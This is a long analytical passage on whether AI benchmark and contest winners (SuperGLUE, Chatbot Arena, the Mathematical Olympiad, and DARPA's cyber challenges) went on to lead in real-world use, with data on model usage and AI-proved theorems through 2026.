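GPT-3 was tested differently from the leaders. Developers normally fine-tuned their models for SuperGLUE, which means training a general model further on examples of a particular task. For the organisers' BERT baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task, using between 250 and 101,000 training examples per task.

OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 on the SuperGLUE tasks. It put up to 32 worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to continue the pattern. GPT-3 did well on some tasks, but when it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

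Fine-tuning makes sense for a company that needs one narrow job done many times, such as sorting complaints by subject. But fine-tuning also rewards a model for learning the exact form of the questions, and developers found tricks that worked only on particular tests. On GLUE's version of the pronoun task, many entrants submitted the most common answer to every question because their models couldn't score higher. Others later raised accuracy to 90.4% by using a simple rule to generate extra training examples.

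We learn much less from the method about how a model will handle a request that its developers never prepared for. GPT-3 was already fairly good at handling such requests in 2020, and people could use it for many different jobs without collecting training data for each. OpenAI then made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a later model on conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, to make it helpful across all sorts of requests.

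SuperGLUE also left out most of what people now do with chatbots. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that a computer could score reliably, so they excluded free writing, for which the automatic measures weren't good enough. They also excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge, such as understanding medical notes. These choices were sensible for a benchmark, but they meant that entrants earned no points for writing a good letter, explaining a diagnosis or fixing a program.

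The name probably encouraged people to expect more. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises researchers for treating GLUE as a general marker of progress in language processing. Like ImageNet's rankings, the scores were better evidence about methods than about which company would make the most useful product.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023, lets visitors ask whatever they like. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure:

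1. A visitor types a prompt.
2. The site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad".
4. Only then does the site reveal the models' names.

Hiding the names stops people from voting for a model because they already like its brand. It also makes the vote different from a purchase, because buyers consider the brand, the price and whether the product works with their other software.

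The organisers can't rank models simply by the share of votes they win, since some models face stronger opponents than others. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired comparisons. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility. If u_A and u_B are the two models' utilities, then

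P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

The Arena publishes ratings on a logarithmic scale like the one chess players use, where R = 400 × log10(u) plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1400 and B is rated 1300, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. Leaving ties aside, A would still lose more than one vote in three with a 100-point lead. With a 17-point lead, its chance of winning would be only 52.4%.

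The software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models don't have to be compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. But the method assumes that the comparisons are a fair sample and that strength is consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C. This can fail if, for example, A is good at programming and C is good at poetry, and visitors ask for different things at different times.

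### Private tests and unequal data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the sample was unfair. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025 to look for models that companies were testing under false names.

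"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found 27 unreleased variants from Meta and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 when the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images was included. A company could test several versions and publish the score of only the one it chose to release. More attempts would give it a better chance of a lucky score, as with Baidu's extra ImageNet submissions.

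Private testing might also explain some rapid changes in first place. An experimental Gemini model from Google took the lead on November 14, 2024. A new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another experimental Gemini model took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues think Google is unlikely to have retaken the lead so quickly without testing several versions at once.

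It is less clear how much the practice raised scores. The paper's simulation results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, says that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

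In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the results were within the expected noise. That is true, but it is also a reason not to take small differences in rank seriously, since even a gain of 11 points could move a model up a place or two in a crowded part of the table. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one is an improvement, as LMArena says, but only as measured by what Arena voters like.

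The companies also received very different amounts of data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt visitors send it and can use those prompts for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. The most heavily used model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a start-up.

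LMArena took the paper to claim that open models' share was 8.8%, and objected that it was 40.9%. The paper's actual figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. This is a reasonable aim for a website, but it gives the developers of leading models more material for building their next ones.

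Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of examples to find out whether Arena data helps. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The added data helped little on other tests, which suggests that the model had learned what Arena visitors ask for rather than improved in general. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would carry over to human votes.

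Both sides had interests in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any company could submit variants if there was capacity, and it had helped Cohere test nine. But it promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes.

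### The Maverick that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in early April 2025. At the time, Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Meta's announcement that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable model was a different version.

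Within days, the organisers published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A Meta spokesperson quoted by The Verge said the company experimented with all types of custom variants and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

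LMArena then tested the released version. Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time, and quotes a social media post that puts it 32nd. The released Maverick ranked higher on the research group Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, where it was 15th of 101 models at launch, according to the group's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

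Meta's announcement included the word "experimental", so a careful reader had some warning. But a developer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have been relying on results for a model they couldn't get. The votes may have been honest. People apparently liked the chattier answers, and a company that wanted a friendly chatbot might have preferred that version too.

### What developers used in 2025

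*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the use of language models with their scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks. The paper counts tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can use hundreds of models, and also studies companies' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers usually pay by the token. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon, but the study covers models from many companies.

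In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on this index. But half of the tokens came from models that scored 0.44 or less, and 90% came from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

The need for a high score depended on the job. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for people translating text. A wrong line of code can stop a program from running, so it can be worth paying more to avoid one. Someone translating thousands of product descriptions may prefer a cheaper model that is nearly as good.

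**Price** matters, but its effect is hard to separate from that of quality, because better models usually cost more. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, found that price and usage were barely correlated across models. Demirer and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between companies that host the same open model at different prices, and found that a 10% lower price went with about 11% more use. OpenRouter's software can choose the host automatically, partly by price, so some of this effect comes from the software rather than its customers.

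Price and benchmark scores did not fully determine which language models people used in 2025. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose only temporarily, from about 25% in January to 45% in August, and was back to 25% by December. Customers may have worried about privacy or support, or closed models may have been better in ways the benchmarks missed.

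Where a company buys its AI can limit which models it can use. During the study period, the main closed models on Azure were from OpenAI and xAI, so a company that bought all its AI through Azure couldn't switch to Anthropic's Claude, however highly it ranked.

Some evidence on habit comes from Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly fell. On Azure, more than half of companies used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one model.

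Even so, the leaders changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. None of the ten most-used models in December existed in February. xAI gained much of its share with Grok Code Fast 1, which it sold as a fast, cheap model for programming rather than the most capable one. An accurate ranking can be a poor forecast for the following year if all the models in it are about to be replaced.

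### Different leaders in 2026

By late 2026 the top of the ranking and the top of the usage table had moved even further apart. Here are four ways of deciding who was ahead:

| Measure | Date | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, then OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week ending November 22, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, with 31% of all tokens |
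| Spending on OpenRouter | Late 2026 | Closed models, with nearly three quarters |
| American businesses paying through Ramp | May 2026 | Anthropic with 41%, OpenAI with 39% |

*Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model processed 65 trillion tokens that week, more than three times as many as the three American models in the top nine combined. The next three models in the ranking were also Chinese.

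American companies were also among these customers. The financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that in July 2026 Chinese models handled a record of about 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, up from under 10% in early 2025. DeepSeek had become their most popular choice. In September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max an Artificial Analysis score of 53.4, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, one of the American leaders. But the models with the most traffic were mainly cheaper "Flash" versions.

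OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models went from 31% of tokens in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, but closed models kept nearly three quarters of the spending. These shares imply that the average token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open model. Many customers were evidently still willing to pay much more to use closed models for some of their work.

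Token counts also give extra weight to agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November. In October, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's, because an agent keeps rereading its earlier work. One developer with a busy coding agent can therefore count for more than dozens of people asking questions. OpenRouter warns that its token rankings don't measure users, spending or quality.

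Business payments match the benchmark ranking better. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. The top two companies in the Artificial Analysis ranking in November were also the top two among Ramp's customers in May. These data can't show that the ranking caused the sales, especially since the payments came first. Money and good engineers could have produced both the high rankings and the sales, as with other contests.

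Begeek also says that companies switch easily between AI suppliers, which seems to conflict with the 2025 evidence on habit. Both could be right if companies add a second supplier without dropping the first. The market has been growing fast enough for this. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product in September.

A high rank therefore seems a fair guide to which companies can charge high prices, but a poor one to which models will be used most. It is also a poor way to choose between close rivals. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) warns companies that choosing a model by its raw score treats an uncertain ranking as settled.

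All these sources miss a large part of the market. OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a model's maker or uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT at home. Ramp records payments by its business customers, so a company that runs an open model on its own computers might not show up.

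## Mathematics: from Olympiad scores to new theorems

Price and habit affect which language models people use, so usage is only a rough guide to ability. Mathematics offers better evidence, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025, and both proved new theorems in 2026. Anthropic also proved new theorems in 2026, though it had not been among the laboratories that reached the gold-medal standard. Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect Olympiad scores in July 2026, but neither has become known for new theorems.

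### Six problems, 42 points

The IMO is an annual contest for students under 20. They write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, as the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* shows, so a perfect score is 42. The 2026 contest in Shanghai had 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that only seven got full marks.

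*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. The systems had advantages that the student contestants didn't. People translated the problems into a formal language for them, and Willison notes that the systems took up to three days to solve some.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, solving the first five problems but not the sixth. Both worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

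At that point, the contest still clearly separated stronger AI systems from weaker ones. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that the best models then available to the public scored less than 40% on the same problems.

### The 2026 scores

Huawei makes phones and network equipment, and Xiaohongshu runs a social network known in English as RedNote. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of the three in its family. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned any human help and that it had sent its answers to the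 organisers for grading.

NVIDIA also entered officially and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain that three versions of an open model made 384 attempts at each problem in the first round. The models then judged the attempts and revised the best ones, without using the internet or proof-checking software. The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its internal checks had put the total at about 32 because they scored the answers to the two hardest problems higher than the official graders did.

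There may have been other official entrants, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* noted that more laboratories might announce scores in the following days. Outsiders also tested models. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported that all four scored 42.

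In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful test. They ran each of five models in its maker's coding software, then in AutoFyn, their own system, in which a model plans, criticises and revises its work over many rounds. They gave no marks to a proof that left out an essential step. A different AI model checked each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the checks.

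| Model | Maker | Score in the maker's software | Score in AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 42 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 40 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 20.7 | 32 |

Changes in elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort used to get a model's best performance) took GLM 5.2 from well below the gold cutoff to above it, with no change to the model. An Olympiad score therefore describes a model together with the software around it. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-software maker Cline, reports that even DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash model reached 30 points. Cline counted only the model's best attempt at each problem, which inflates the score, and the 12 cents excludes the cost of failed attempts.

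### New theorems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this makes it NP-hard, for many optimisation problems, to find an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. NP-hard means that a fast way to do this would also solve a huge range of other difficult problems. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

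The same month, Anthropic's Claude refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the hypothesis held that no method could take substantially fewer than n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude found the original algorithm, and the two researchers, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success, simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

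The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n². The result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems couldn't have faster solutions either.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The next day OpenAI proved that the exponent in the best possible running time for multiplying large matrices is exactly 9/4 (Aaronson 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT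 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

Google DeepMind's results have attracted less attention. Liu reports that in February its agent Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry, a field close to number theory, without human intervention. Aletheia also solved four open problems in a study of 700 that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Aaronson writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that another DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine more in May.

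These proofs are direct evidence of field capability, because research mathematicians want new theorems proved. Counting manuscripts is a cruder measure, because about half of OpenAI's were unverified on release. Within days, the company had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that a checking agent called OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, though Liu helped develop OSVerify and so has a stake in that finding.

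### From the 2025 scores to the 2026 theorems

Someone who predicted in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would likely lead in research mathematics would have been mostly right, but would have missed Anthropic. By late 2026, these were the three most successful laboratories in the field.

| Organisation | IMO 2025 | IMO 2026 | Research results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35, unofficial | 40 to 42, unofficial | Unique Games Conjecture; VP ≠ VNP; matrix multiplication |
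| Google DeepMind | 35, official | – | 13 Erdős problems; a paper in arithmetic geometry |
| Anthropic | – | 42, unofficial | 3SUM; Riemann hypothesis; VP ≠ VNP |
| Xiaohongshu | – | 42, official | None in Liu's history |
| Huawei | – | 42, announced by the company | None in Liu's history |
| NVIDIA | – | 30, official | None in Liu's history |

OpenAI probably leads by volume of work, so mathematics provisionally fits the first outcome, in which the winning organisation led. This classification depends on accepting OpenAI's unofficial score. If only official entrants count, Google won in 2025 and OpenAI hadn't entered, so mathematics fits the fourth outcome instead. A ranking that weighted the theorems' fame above their number might put Anthropic first, but Anthropic had no gold-level score in 2025.

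The 2025 result may also have added little to what people already knew. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Google's Deep Think model had already shown similar ability on US olympiad problems in May 2025. Even that was not very surprising, because in March OpenAI's public o3-mini model had seemed to have much of what it needed to solve many of those problems. Both companies also had far more money and computing power than most of their rivals, so they would have been obvious candidates to lead even without a contest.

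First Proof, a test closer to research, came in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current work. Experts judged about five of OpenAI's proofs correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. The results were good evidence that both laboratories' systems could do parts of real research, but ten lemmas were too few to show which laboratory was ahead.

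Less than five months have passed since the perfect scores of 2026, so it is too early to say that they failed as a forecast. Huawei and Xiaohongshu may not be trying to prove theorems. But their scores are no reason to expect them to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI, whose public models also scored 42.

### How a ceiling hides differences

A test stops separating entrants once most of them can answer nearly everything. Suppose that one system solves 95% of Olympiad-level problems and another solves 99.5%. If success on one problem is independent of success on the others, the chance of a perfect paper is

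P(42 points) = p^6

where p is the chance of solving each problem. The first system gets full marks 74% of the time and the second 97% of the time. They both score 42 in about 71% of contests, even though the first fails ten times as often.

The difference would matter much more in a long piece of research. If a proof needed 100 steps of the same difficulty, with only one try at each, the first system would succeed about 0.6% of the time and the second about 61%. Real systems check their work and try again, so their chances of success fall more slowly as proofs get longer. But one wrong lemma can waste all the work built on it, as Liu points out, and research proofs can run to hundreds of pages.

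Liu lists other differences too. Olympiad problems come from a fixed syllabus, always have a solution, and resemble a large archive of past problems that models can train on. A research question may be unanswerable with existing methods, and a technique that worked on one problem often fails on the next. Published papers are also incomplete as training material, because mathematicians rarely write up failed attempts.

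The contest can still identify weaker systems. Hasan and colleagues ran the three lower-scoring models 18 times in total on Problem 3 of the 2026 contest, and none solved it. But the contest no longer separates the top models, even when they are run under identical conditions. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved all six problems in the same software. That software, running GPT-5.6, also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a contest for undergraduates.

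Harder tests can still separate strong models, though perhaps not for long. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult math problems. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, while the later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 still reflected a difference between the models, but such gaps will mean less as their successors approach 100%.

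### Compute, unreleased models and the choice of problems

Another reading of the results is that contest scores had little to do with who proved the theorems. The leading laboratories had models that nobody else could use, could afford to run them on thousands of problems, and chose which problems to attempt.

Unreleased models account for much of OpenAI's record. In May 2026 one of them disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points, and the public had no access to it (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The Olympiad scores of public models don't measure how good such a model is. They may not even rank the laboratories correctly, since one company can hold back a stronger model than another does.

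The role of computing power is harder to judge because the companies rarely publish full costs. In August OpenAI released proofs on ten open problems and said each cost less than $2,000 at its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) notes that this excludes spending on problems the company didn't solve. The October manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems and contain 372 families of results, or roughly one success for every eleven problems. At that rate, a laboratory that could afford only 100 attempts would expect about nine successes.

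NVIDIA's Olympiad entry suggests that adding computing power has limited benefits. All of its submitted proofs were ready within the first 100 minutes, and the search found nothing better before the deadline. When the researchers let the search continue, it found a partial solution to Problem 6 after more than eight hours. Independent mathematicians gave that solution four points out of seven. The search made no progress on Problem 3.

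The choice of problems depends partly on people. Alpöge took part in five of the results that Liu lists for Claude, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Anthropic's record might look quite different if Alpöge had worked elsewhere. Outside researchers can also get more from a public model than its maker's own software does. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, even with an expert's guidance, but found one in 20 hours without human help when it ran in Pharos, a system Liu helped to build.

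This reading explains the gap between the perfect scorers and the theorem provers better than Olympiad ability does, since both groups have that ability. The quality of the models still matters. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, although Anthropic's version is somewhat stronger (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Mathematicians had been working on the problem since the late 1970s, and few of the many organisations that could have chosen it had models capable of solving it.

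Laboratories also pick their own research problems and can choose to announce only their successes, whereas every official Olympiad entrant faces the same six problems, so its failures count against it. Noam Brown of OpenAI admitted in August that "we did try other major problems without success", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Unless OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind list their failed attempts, outsiders can't tell which laboratory solves the largest share of the problems it tries.

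## Cybersecurity: the DARPA contests and the models that now find flaws

A software flaw is easy to check once someone has found it. If an input makes a program crash, anyone can confirm this by running the program on that input. DARPA has held two contests in finding and repairing flaws automatically: the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025.

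Neither winner has gone on to lead in real-world use. In 2026, the strongest tools for finding software flaws appear to be general models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company had a team in the second contest's final, although every finalist used their models. Cybersecurity therefore provisionally fits the fourth outcome, in which the leader had not entered the contest.

### Machines against machines

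More than 100 American organisations registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and DARPA cut them to seven for the final in Las Vegas. Brumley (2018) describes the rules in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. DARPA sent each team's computer new programs without their source code. Without human help, the computer had to find flaws, prove them with attacks that worked against the other teams' copies, and repair its own copies. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

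Teams also lost points if their repairs removed a function or slowed the program down. Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built the winning system, Mayhem, writes that if a repair slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to leave the flaw in.

fuzyll (2016), a security researcher's blog, reconstructs the scoring from DARPA's published data. For each program in each round,

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

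Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly. Security ran from 1 to 2, with 2 for a program that no rival had broken. Evaluation also ran from 1 to 2, and rose with the number of rivals the team's attack worked against. A perfect performance earned 400 points. A system that did nothing would have earned 200, or 100 if a rival had broken its program.

Added up over the whole final, doing nothing would have been a strong strategy:

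| System | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 |
| A system that did nothing (fuzyll's estimate) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 |
| The other four finalists | 236,248 to 251,759 |

An idle computer could have taken third place and $750,000, though this estimate may be somewhat too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked against unrepaired ones. But Mayhem itself did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, because it was receiving data too slowly, and it still won. It had built its whole advantage over an idle system in the first 30 rounds. Mayhem was evidently good at the task while it was working, but a 3% lead over Xandra is weak evidence that it was the best of the seven systems.

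The organisers of the annual hacking contest for people, held the same week, then invited Mayhem to play. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, predicted that any finish above last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555, although it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

### What became of Mayhem

ForAllSecure turned the winning system into a product that people used. Eversden (2020) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, gave the company a five-year, $45 million contract to test the software in weapon systems. Air Force, Navy and Army units had already been testing prototypes for more than three years, and the company went through ten versions in that time. Brumley said that in DARPA's contest a system "really only has to work for the developers",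 whereas a product has to be installed repeatedly at sites its makers have never seen.

The company, renamed Mayhem Security, stayed small. Bugcrowd, which organises outside hackers to look for flaws in its customers' software, bought it in late 2025. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reports that Mayhem had 11 employees and had raised at least $36 million. SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem* repeats Bugcrowd's statement that the deal nearly doubled Bugcrowd's valuation, which earlier reports had put above $1 billion. That increase would imply a very high price for a company of 11 people, and the companies did not disclose the terms.

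OSS-Fuzz was probably the most relied-on automatic flaw-finder in the five years after the contest. Google, which had no team among the seven finalists, launched the free service in December 2016 to test open-source programs continuously. OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Mayhem also found 67% of its flaws in the final by fuzzing, but the technique was much older than the contest, so its later spread doesn't show that the winner's method went on to lead. For DARPA's second contest, the organisers built every task in the final on OSS-Fuzz.

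### A second contest, with real software

The AI Cyber Challenge dropped the attacks on rivals and set a task closer to what software developers need. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the main study of the final, describes how the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as the network tool Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on historical ones for inspiration, so that language models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

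Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal. DARPA (2024) gave each of the top seven $2 million and a place in the final, which took place the next summer. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A system could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | Most points available |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 2 |
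| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 |
| A verdict on whether a report of a flaw is correct | 1 |
| A bundle linking the items that concern the same flaw | 7, or a loss of up to 7 if any link is wrong |

Proofs, repairs and verdicts lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. The organisers also multiplied each team's score on a task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing and a team with 50% lost about 6%, but a team with 30% lost 24%. The rule left room for experiments while discouraging teams from flooding developers with bad reports.

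Team Atlanta won by a wide margin. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second, and Theori, an American and South Korean one, came third. Trail of Bits (2025) gives the prizes as $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

| Team | Final score | Total spending | Spending on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
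| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | $11,500 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | $600 |

### Flaws found and what they cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43, or 68%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some early news reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. All these figures are combined totals, so a buyer of one system should expect it to find fewer flaws.

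The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 flaws and 11 repairs. CyberScoop reports that all 11 repairs were to Java programs, and that the systems repaired none of the six real flaws in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 repairs in the full competition database. Most of the Java flaws on their list made a program run out of memory or overflow its stack. Such flaws can take a service offline but are usually less serious than those that let an intruder take control.

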